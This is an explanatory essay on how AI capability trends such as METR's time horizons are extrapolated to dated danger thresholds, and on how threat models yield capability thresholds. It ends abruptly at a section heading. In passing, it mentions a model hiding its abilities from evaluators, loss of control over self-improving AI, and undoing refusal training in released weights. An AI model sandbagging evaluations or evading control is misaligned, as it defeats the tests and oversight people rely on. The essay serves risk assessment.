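# From AI capability trends to danger thresholds: how the argument works and what it leaves unproven

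## From a rising curve to a dated warning: the parts of the argument

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster, or that could let a model cause one by itself. Independent evaluators and government institutes also run tests. Scores have risen quickly, and many of the people who follow them extend the trend to estimate when models will reach a level at which some particular harm becomes possible, such as a biological attack by people without specialist training. The estimate can be a warning (models will reach the level by 2027, say) or a reassurance (they will not reach it in the next six months). Either way, it depends on several claims that test scores cannot establish.

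### The terms

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, the steps that lead to it, and the capabilities those steps need. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways analysts build threat models. They may start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and ask how an AI model could contribute, or start with what AI models can do and ask how someone might misuse it.

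A capability threshold is the level of model capability at which a harm becomes possible or much more likely under a given threat model. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, or a probability of harm, that somebody judges unacceptable. Older industries routinely use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold describes what a model can do but does not specify how often people will be harmed. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. So they advise companies to use risk thresholds when choosing capability thresholds, and then to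 rely mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions. Most companies have taken up only the second half of that advice; *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks.

Nobody can observe a capability directly, so evaluators use an indicator, a measured quantity that stands for it, usually a test score. The indicator behind many dated claims is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software and research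 tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and worked out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. For o3, an OpenAI model of that period, it was about 110 minutes. The researchers also found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A household example shows how a curve, a line and a date go together. A family keeps its medicines on a high shelf and pencils its daughter's height on a door frame. She is 95 centimetres tall and grows seven centimetres a year, and her parents reckon that at 116 centimetres she will be able to reach the shelf. So they have three years. The pencil marks are the indicator and 116 centimetres is the threshold. But the girl may have a growth spurt. The marks record her height, while what matters is her reach, and next month she may drag a chair across the kitchen. The bottles may also have caps that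 she cannot open, in which case reaching the shelf does her no harm at all. (One thing differs with AI: the time horizon has grown by doubling, so forecasters count doublings up to the line where the parents count centimetres.)

### Where the practice came from

METR proposed in 2023 that developers should publish rules tying safeguards to capabilities. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework. Under these rules, if a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. The UK Government similarly recommended in its 2023 paper on emerging safety processes that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each one, and be ready to pause if those measures were missing.

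The practice became an international expectation in May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, the UK Government announced. The company commitments were voluntary, but the practice spread. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to describe their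 thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define risk tiers by model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached.

In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold. Combining that distance with a growth rate gives a projected date for the breach. The companies also agreed to explain how they had decided on their thresholds. Two years later, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, judged that companies had set them "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". The commitments left room for this because they allow a company to define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment setting. A company can therefore mark the point of intolerable risk without estimating the risk.

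### Five premises

Written out in full, the inference from a rising indicator to a date for danger has five premises:

1. The indicator has this value now.
2. It will keep growing at this rate.
3. The threat model needs this level of capability.
4. The indicator measures that capability.
5. Once models reach the level, harm becomes likely enough to matter.

Published claims usually include arguments for the first two premises, the current value and the growth rate, but simply assert the rest. This is understandable, because AI evaluators can get those two directly from a dataset but mostly lack the knowledge of laboratories, criminals and defences that the other premises require.

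Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a warning from June 2026, shows the pattern. It gives time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Going from an hour and a half to 12 hours in a year takes three doublings, hence Anthropic's figure of one doubling roughly every four months. Anthropic writes that if the trend holds, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. The arithmetic supports this date, since two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, which is 2.7 doublings above 12 hours, and at four months each those doublings end in early 2027. Anthropic also considers whether the curve may flatten or chips and electricity may run short, and explains why it thinks the trend is unlikely to fail.

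The danger described in the essay is that people could lose control of AI systems able to build their own successors. This part of the argument has much less support. Anthropic does offer evidence that skill at software tasks carries over to AI research. In one recurring test, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. But Anthropic names no task length at which a model could build its successor, and it reports that models still fall well short of people in choosing which goals to pursue. "Weeks" is therefore an easily pictured point on the curve that Anthropic did not derive from a threat model. Anthropic says only that full self-improvement "might" raise the risk of losing control.

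Even the well-argued premises are less certain than a plotted line suggests. For the curve's current value, METR (2026) put the error bars on its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models, because those models were nearing the top of what the test could measure. The METR researcher Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, uncertainty about the current value alone moves the crossing date by over a year. Later, in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

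Cotra's own case concerns the growth rate. In January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but recent growth looked as if it might be faster, so she raised her median to 24. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative, even though she had used good data and allowed for faster growth.

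Whether the indicator measures the right capability depends on what the attacker or the rogue system has to do. METR found time horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model works a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons for that kind of work also double every four months, they trail the software curve by about two years, and a threat model that depends on them gets a correspondingly later date. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objects that tests favour tasks a computer can grade as passed or failed, while real work is messier. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in actual research than the benchmark curves imply, and that the gap widened over the months up to October 2026. His evidence comes from ordinary research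 work, so it bears most directly on forecasts of automated AI research, and it is unclear how far it applies to other threats such as cyberattacks.

The next step in the argument is from capability to harm. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. A capability score may help estimate the probability of success, but it doesn't measure how many people want to try. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and much less how likely that was, although attackers may lack access to the model and society may strengthen its defences. The habit has persisted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance in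 numbers, because the framework attaches no probability to any of the harms it lists. Some of those harms run to millions of deaths, so even a small probability might be enough to matter, but someone still has to estimate it.

### Warnings and reassurances

People use the same five premises both to warn and to reassure. A warning is a claim that models will cross the line by a certain date, such as Anthropic's statement about 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave another that November. All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. A reassurance is a claim that models will not cross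 the line before a certain date, such as METR's claim in November 2025 about autonomous agents over the following six months.

A warning and a reassurance call for opposite assumptions. Assuming fast growth, a low threshold and a test that overstates the models' abilities brings the predicted crossing date forward. An evaluator who wants to reassure should make these assumptions, because if the curve still stays below the threshold until the stated date, the conclusion holds with room to spare. In a warning, the same assumptions raise alarm before the evidence justifies it, and a government may act on that alarm at great cost. Slow growth and a high threshold are cautious assumptions for a warning but dangerous ones for a reassurance.

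Cotra's forecast shows how underestimating growth can leave a warning correct but make a reassurance wrong. She had put the 20th percentile for the end of 2026 at around 15 hours, meaning she thought it about 80% likely that models would exceed that. By June, METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Because growth was faster than she had assumed, a warning that models would pass 15 hours by December would have come true about six months early, while a reassurance that they would stay below 15 hours until then would have failed.

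Reassurances and warnings also rely on the premises to different degrees. A reassurance hardly needs the claim that harm becomes likely above the threshold. It needs harm to be unlikely below the threshold, which must therefore be a true minimum, with no easier route to the same disaster. Google DeepMind aims at this when it defines its thresholds as the minimal capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm. A warning needs reaching the threshold to be enough to make harm likely, and developers do not claim that for their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum states that a model can have the capability without harm following, and it treats a crossing as a reason for closer assessment and perhaps stronger safeguards. A company has good reason to set such a threshold low, so that the safeguards arrive in time. A forecaster who extends a curve to that threshold is therefore estimating when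 the company should start taking precautions, which may be well before harm becomes likely.

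## How a threshold is derived from a threat model

Extrapolating a capability trend gives a crossing date only if someone has already set a threshold. In principle, an analyst sets the threshold by working backwards from a harm. The analyst picks a scenario, breaks it into stages, and finds the stage where attackers usually fail. The analyst then states what a model would have to do to get attackers past that stage, and chooses a test and a score that would show the model can do it. Most published thresholds omit some of these steps.

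### Working back from the harm

A scenario needs an actor, a target and a means. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds its cyberattack scenarios from existing lists of each. The actors come from a five-level scale that runs from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states on their top-priority operations. The targets come from official lists of critical sectors such as finance and health care, and the means come from a study of real incidents. Combining the lists gives 560 scenarios, which is too many to model. The researchers drop the implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favour attacks that have been common in the past. They also look for cases where a language model would make attackers more skilled, let them attack more often, or let them do something new. They acknowledge that this selection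 favours familiar attacks, but consider that acceptable because they look only 12 months ahead. This is a bigger problem for a threshold meant to last longer, because a threat missing from the list gets no threshold.

To find the stages, the analyst works backward from the damage to the attacker's first move, asking at each point what must have happened just before. Murray and colleagues keep splitting stages until an expert could reasonably estimate each one's chance of success, and they leave out any step the attacker doesn't need.

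Some stages hold attackers back much more than others. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Rodriguez and colleagues, who call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources, then measure how much AI reduces the resources it needs. Another way to find bottlenecks is to look for the stage with the lowest chance of success. If attackers already get through a stage nine times in ten, AI help that guaranteed success at that stage would increase the number of successful attacks by only 11%.

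The analyst then needs an indicator for the capability that would get attackers through the bottleneck. Convenience has a lot of influence on this choice. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Results from such questions are easy to compare across companies and over time, but a question that a computer can grade may not closely match what attackers need at the stage where they fail.

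An invented example shows how a threat model can produce an estimate of yearly loss. Suppose 100 criminal groups each try 20 times a year to extort small companies by locking up their data. They must get into the network (which they manage 30% of the time), gain administrator rights (20%), spread to the other machines (50%) and lock the data before anyone stops them (80%). Multiplying these rates gives a 2.4% chance of success, so 2,000 attempts lead to 48 successful attacks. If each attack costs $500,000, the yearly loss is $24 million.

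Now suppose a regulator will accept at most $36 million of extra loss a year because of AI. The total loss may then rise to $60 million, which corresponds to 120 successful attacks, or a success rate of 6%. If a model helps only with gaining administrator rights, the groups' success rate at that stage would have to rise from 20% to 50% for the loss to reach the limit. The capability threshold is the level of skill that produces this rise, and the remaining step is to find the corresponding test score.

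But if AI also lets the groups double their attempts to 4,000, a 3% success rate is enough to cause the same loss, and they need to succeed at the administrator stage only 25% of the time. The threshold drops from a large improvement in skill to a slight one, even though the regulator tolerates the same loss as before.

### Naming a capability and asking experts

Companies mostly describe a capability in words and have experts judge whether a model has it, without going on to the arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI's framework of April 2025, in which a model reaches the "High" level for cyberattacks if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. A model equipped with tools reaches the "Critical"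 level if it can, without human help, find flaws unknown to the software's makers in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold depends on expected harm. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's description of High without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

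The 2024 wordings for biological weapons left just as much room. Google's referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats, and OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance" for someone with basic training. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, noted that companies had published such thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them. He didn't hold this against them, because a company that waited for thorough research might wait for years. (Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

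His own sketch sets out some of the missing reasoning. He uses "tripwire" to mean a capability that should trigger costly precautions. He kept a candidate only if a plausible threat model connected it to a danger beyond those society already faces, and if easy precautions would not be enough. The potential damage also had to be very high, which he defined as a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The capability had to be testable and might also have to arrive fairly soon. Six candidates met these criteria: helping novices make chemical or biological weapons, helping state programmes make worse ones, making professional persuasion far cheaper, raising a middling state's cyber operations to the level of the best, greatly speeding up the discovery or use of software flaws, and automating AI research.

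The tripwire for novices has the clearest derivation. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. An expert might be able to coach a novice from a distance, so an expert adviser may be what an untrained attacker is missing. Karnofsky therefore sets the tripwire at a model that advises as effectively as a human expert. With its help, someone with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise, must have "a substantial chance" of succeeding. He adds that the danger also depends on society's other defences, such as controls on the supply of made-to-order DNA.

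The threat model supplies the kind of capability and the standard of comparison. It can't determine what counts as a substantial chance, because that depends on how many people would try and how much risk society will accept. Karnofsky generally offers illustrative figures for terms like this, which others can adjust to their own tolerance for risk.

Karnofsky's reasoning about software flaws is looser. The 2017 NotPetya attack relied largely on two exploits and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. He thinks yearly damage could plausibly reach tens of billions if exploits like these became far more common and defenders could not keep up. The corresponding tripwire is a model that "dramatically" speeds up the discovery of such flaws. He considers the case for this tripwire weaker than for some of the others, partly because software makers could use the same models to find and fix flaws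 first.

Karnofsky also wants each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, novices would attempt safe laboratory tasks as difficult as real weapons work, some with the model and some without. Evaluators can then use easier-to-run tests of skills that the limit eval requires, since a model that fails those would presumably fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval may still lack the dangerous capability, but nobody has a practical way left to check, so Karnofsky would have the developer act as if the capability were probably there.

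Without such a test, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends heavily on a few people's opinions. Anthropic has a threshold, CB-2, for models that could replace the extremely specialised expertise behind a novel chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that its model Mythos 5.1 did not meet it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold, based on the public evidence. But it criticises the finding for relying too heavily on subjective judgements by a small number of experts, and Anthropic for not asking third parties for even a preliminary assessment. Experts are worth asking because they can consider details that no test score covers. But a different group of equally qualified experts might interpret the same wording as requiring a different level of capability,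 and an outsider can't easily tell which group is right.

### Starting from expected harm

Koessler and colleagues describe how a company can use a risk threshold to guide a capability threshold. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps the paths from a model's capabilities to harm, and then looks for the level of capability at which the risk exceeds that limit.

Even the first of these steps involves several decisions. The limit has to cover a stated kind of harm over a stated period. Twelve months would suit a company's yearly cycle but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase, measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The limit also depends on whether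 a risk is split into parts. American rocket launches once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, which the industry later replaced with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

How much risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and other industries don't agree on it. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits on the annual probability that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A company that borrows its limit from elsewhere can therefore choose among limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

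Murray and colleagues supply a method for getting from capability to risk. Once they have their scenarios and stages, they estimate every quantity for attackers who do not use AI, relying on past incidents and case studies, and an expert reviews the figures. To see whether this review would catch mistakes, they falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending them to one reviewer. He objected to all three. (It is a reassuring result, though from one person.)

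They then pick a benchmark for each stage and rank its tasks by difficulty. The crucial step is asking experts how likely an attacker with full access to a model would be to get through the stage if a given task were the hardest one the model could solve. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The researchers aim to ask this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and fill in the values between them, which gives a curve from test score to the attacker's chance of success. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them.

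When attackers must succeed at every stage, the probabilities multiply, as in the invented example. When either of two methods would be enough, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so a 20% chance with a deceptive email and a 10% chance through a software flaw give a 28% chance overall. A computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, which gives a range of yearly losses for each test score. The threshold is the score at which the loss passes the acceptable limit. A cautious regulator might use the upper end of the range, which would lower the threshold.

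Of the usual methods, only this one derives the threshold from a harm, but its inputs are much less reliable than its procedure. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from experts in both AI and the relevant field, and such experts are scarce. Murray and colleagues have also tried using language models to simulate the experts, and the models' estimates closely followed the trend of one of two human groups.

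Murray and colleagues list further weaknesses in their method. It does not let the number of attackers grow as success becomes easier, and it probably understates the total risk where rare, enormous attacks cause most of the damage. It also assumes that test scores reflect a model's full ability. If evaluators fail to draw out that ability, or the model hides it, the estimates for all the stages are too low at once. The researchers expect that this possibility would outweigh every other quantity in the calculation if they included it.

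Because the estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues leave room for judgement at the end. A company might find that its threshold allows too much risk and still keep it, because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible, but it also gives a company that dislikes the result an excuse to ignore it, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

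### Estimating stages or asking for the total

Some researchers doubt that anyone should estimate the stages. They would instead show experts a model, explain what it can do, and ask how much damage it is likely to cause in a year.

Murray and colleagues give three reasons for estimating risk one stage of an attack at a time. Experts are less accurate when they estimate the total directly, because they must keep many factors in mind at once. Benchmarks test fairly narrow skills, so they match single stages better than whole attacks. Defenders can also see which stages the risk comes from and decide where to spend their money. Koessler and colleagues add that different assessors can judge different stages. A company that wants a low estimate for biological attacks would then have to influence both the person who judges how an attacker would acquire a pathogen and the person who judges its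 release.

Those who prefer to ask for the total worry more about what the stages leave out. If an attack turns out to be very profitable, more criminals will take it up. Companies that lose enough money will improve their defences, and governments may step in. An expert estimating the total can allow for these reactions, but multiplying fixed quantities leaves them out. Murray and colleagues concede that splitting a stage means listing the ways an attacker might get through it, and that the list will miss some that an expert judging the whole stage would have allowed for without naming them. Experts may also imagine a different method at each stage, so that their combined answers describe an attack nobody could carry out. Small errors also compound, so if the estimate for each of five stages is 20% too high, the product is about two and a half times the correct figure.

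The two sides also interpret disagreement among experts differently. When experts give very different overall estimates, defenders of the stages suspect that the experts had different attacks in mind and that narrower questions would reveal this. Critics reply that experts who agree on every stage may still disagree about the overall estimate, because they disagree about how the stages fit together. The organisers have already decided that for them, so their agreement on each stage hides how uncertain the overall estimate is.

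The stages have an advantage for setting a threshold, whichever approach is more accurate. An expert's total for one model can show that the model is too dangerous, but it doesn't identify the level of capability at which the next one would be. Organisers could ask for totals at several hypothetical levels of capability, but the experts would then probably have to work through the stages in their heads. It seems best to set the threshold with the stages and ask for a total as a check, since a large gap between the two estimates would suggest that the stages leave out something important. Evidence from real attacks can't yet show which approach is more accurate, because investigators can link so few attacks directly to AI. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before uplift studies in cybersecurity and compare them with the results.

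### Staying below earlier models

A developer whose models trail the best ones can avoid most of this work. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such developers, lets them presume that a model is safe with respect to catastrophic risks if it meets three conditions. It must score below the best models of early 2024 on general tests, and substantially below both those models and human experts on inexpensive tests of dangerous skills. It must also not have been specially trained on chemical or biological data.

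METR leaves the cut-off scores in its template blank and gives reference scores for guidance. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 33% and its older GPT-4o 20%. The cut-off has to be significantly below all of these, so a developer would enter a value under 20%. Reaching the cut-off on any one test ends the presumption, and the developer then has to test for dangerous capabilities directly.

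The unstated argument is presumably that people have used the earlier models widely and no catastrophe has followed. That is real evidence, and unlike an expert's forecast, it comes from real-world use. But it covers the earlier models only as people used them, which for many meant through a company's own service with its safeguards in place. If a developer publishes a new model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), those safeguards may not last. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes that anyone with access to the weights could undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Two models with equal scores can therefore pose different risks.

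This kind of presumption gives a developer some reason for reassurance when its model falls below the old scores. A higher score removes that reason, but the old scores don't indicate how far away the danger is.

In its template, METR deals with this by asking more advanced developers for two values per danger. The first is a score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability, and the second is its best estimate of the score a model with the capability would get. A score below the first value supports a reassurance, a score at or above the second supports a warning, and for scores in between the developer doesn't know whether the model has the capability. Companies that publish a single threshold leave readers to guess which of the two it is. METR leaves both values for developers to fill in. It refers them to Karnofsky's sketch for definitions of the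 dangerous capabilities and leaves space for them to describe how they determined their thresholds.

### Round numbers

Forecasts of the time horizon often use thresholds taken from the calendar. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, projects when the time horizon will reach a skilled person's workday (8 hours), workweek (40 hours), workmonth (167 hours) and workyear (2,000 hours). The workmonth is the workyear divided by twelve. The paper is about when AI changes the software business, and it presents the dates as extrapolations, not predictions of when products will be replaced.

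*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had already used a month as a reference point. Its abstract projects that, if the results carry over to real software work, AI systems will be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years. Like Anthropic's "weeks", a month is easy to picture, but the abstract does not connect it to any harm.

The threat models described here don't imply a threshold of one month either. Karnofsky compares models with expert advisers, state programmes and the cost of persuading a voter. OpenAI's cyber thresholds refer to kinds of targets and degrees of automation. None of these includes a task length. To get one, an analyst would have to find the longest part of the attack that a model must complete without help and work out how long it takes a skilled person. The result could be well below or well above the 167 hours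 in a working month. A month-long operation may consist of 40 half-day jobs, and if a human checks each before the next begins, a time horizon of a few hours might be enough. But an attacker with only one chance would have little use for a model that fails half the time at month-long tasks.

Round numbers have the advantage of being public, easy to remember, and hard to change quietly once a model comes close. And if the time horizon keeps doubling, the choice between neighbouring round numbers matters less than it seems to. A month is about four times as long as a week, so going from one to the other takes two doublings, or eight months if the time horizon doubles every four months. But going from a workday to a workyear takes eight doublings, or more than two and a half years at the same pace. Anyone who uses a round number as a danger line should therefore at least know where the danger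 begins to within a factor of about four, which requires a threat model.

### What makes a threshold defensible

A threshold used to support a claim about when AI models will become dangerous should meet four conditions. First, its author should state the causal step: which actor could get past which obstacle once a model has the capability. Second, the threshold's value should follow from that step, so that a reader can see why it isn't twice as high or half as high. Third, an outsider should be able to test whether a model has reached the threshold. Fourth, the author should set it before seeing the result, because a developer that has just built a model has strong reasons to find that model acceptable.

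OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks is strongest on the causal step. Criminals run into bottlenecks when they try to expand their operations, and a model that removes those bottlenecks lets them attack more. But as Anterola and colleagues observe, OpenAI doesn't specify the bottlenecks or what attackers could do without the model.

The threshold has no numerical value, and OpenAI does not derive "reasonably hardened" from any amount of harm. An outsider could test whether a model completes an attack alone on a simulated company network, but would still have to guess whether OpenAI considers that network reasonably hardened. Anterola and colleagues add that companies often rely on private tests, which makes checking harder. The wording dates from April 2025, before OpenAI built its later models, but fixing it in advance gives limited protection because it is vague and the company can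 decide what it means after seeing the results.

Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4 for biological weapons has the opposite fault, because its threshold is precise but the reason for it is unclear. Anthropic compared how well people planned the acquisition of a biological weapon with and without the model, and set the threshold at five times the score of those without it. The causal step is reasonably clear, since better plans could help an attacker. But *AI and Biological Risk Forecasting Key Capability Thresholds* reports, citing Epoch AI, that it is unclear where the factor of five comes from. The group without the model scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%, so people could reach it only if the scale goes above 100%. To repeat the test, an outsider would need to know how that scale works.

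Fixing a threshold in advance also offers less protection when the threshold is a ratio. Even if Anthropic settled on five before the trial, the score that people with the model had to reach depended on how well the comparison group did. If that group had scored 10%, a score of 50% would have been enough. A more skilled comparison group therefore makes the threshold harder to reach, even though the model and the people who might misuse it are the same. Koessler and colleagues' preference for absolute increases applies here, because five times a tiny chance of a successful attack may still be tiny, while a much smaller multiple of a larger chance could be intolerable.

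Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti that suggests a better way to choose such a number. Righetti supposes that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and estimates how much more likely this would make an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. An analyst could reverse the calculation by starting with an unacceptable chance of an epidemic and working out what increase in that share would produce it. That increase would be the threshold for an uplift trial.

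## Projecting when a curve reaches the threshold

If an indicator keeps doubling at a steady pace, finding the date at which it reaches a threshold takes one line of arithmetic:

time to crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the present value and the threshold. If the threshold is eight times the present value, the logarithm is three, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The doubling time is the hard part, since analysts must estimate it from past models and then assume it will stay the same.

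### From 12 hours to a working month

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The table shows how many days after February 2026 the time horizon would reach a working week, a working month and ten working months at each rate.

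| Doubling time | 40 hours | 167 hours | 1,670 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 155 | 338 | 634 |
| 131 days | 228 | 498 | 933 |
| 196 days | 340 | 745 | 1,396 |

The best models would reach the threshold of a working month in January 2027, mid-2027 or early 2028, depending on which past period the next few years resemble.

The line from 2019 covers the longest period, but it averages over years in which growth sped up. A line through recent models follows the current pace more closely, but a few lucky results can tilt it because the measurements are noisy. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, fitted only the six months up to February 2026 and got a doubling time of 45.5 days. At that pace, models would have passed 167 hours by August. In November, Naam reproduced an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that put the best available models at 30 to 40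 hours (presumably at 50% success). Todd's figure is uncertain because he inferred it from an index of general test scores, but even if the true figure were twice as high, the six-month fit would have been far too fast.

Fitting the trend over a longer window also leaves much uncertainty. For models since 2023, METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 107 to 161 days per doubling, which puts the working month between 406 and 612 days away. The projected date also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a revised set of 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Two versions of GPT-4 scored lower on the new set and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the line steeper. Although METR fitted both lines to mostly the same models, the projected date for a working month moved more than four months earlier.

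All three doubling times in the table date from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. To get a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when t equals h. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this inflated the 50% time horizons of the strongest models, and removing the penalty lowered recent values by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

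The correction hardly changes the crossing date. A 20% cut undoes a third of a doubling, which takes 29 days at the fastest of METR's three rates and 63 days at the slowest. The 12-hour starting value already includes the cut, so only the doubling time needs adjusting. If a two-year series doubles every 89 days, lowering its last point by 20% lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days, and the series reaches a working month two weeks later.

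Other choices in the same analysis matter more. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths brings it down to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is 1.2 doublings below the published value, or three and a half to seven and a half months of progress on the trend. METR considers this allowance very uncertain.

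### What a wrong threshold costs

Raising a threshold tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, whatever the original threshold. That delays the crossing by about 10 months (296 days) at the fastest rate and 21 months (651 days) at the slowest. The delay would be much longer if time horizons grew by a fixed number of hours each year. They grew by about 11 hours in the year to February 2026. At that pace, models would need about 14 years to reach 167 hours and about 150 years to reach 1,670.

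An imprecise threshold therefore matters less when exponential growth is steep. At METR's three rates, setting the threshold at a working month instead of a working week delays the projected date by only six to 13 months, so a government that needs two years to strengthen its defences should start now in either case.

Errors in the threshold matter more for reassurances, because reassurances cover short periods. With a doubling every 89 days, setting the threshold four times too high makes the projected crossing date 178 days too late, an error nearly as long as the period covered by a six-month reassurance.

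An error in the doubling time shifts the projected date more when the threshold is further away, because the error adds up over every doubling needed to reach it. The fastest and slowest rates give dates about six months apart for a threshold of 40 hours, but more than two years apart for a threshold of 1,670 hours. The growth rate is therefore a bigger concern than the exact threshold when forecasting a distant crossing.

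### Thresholds on another scale

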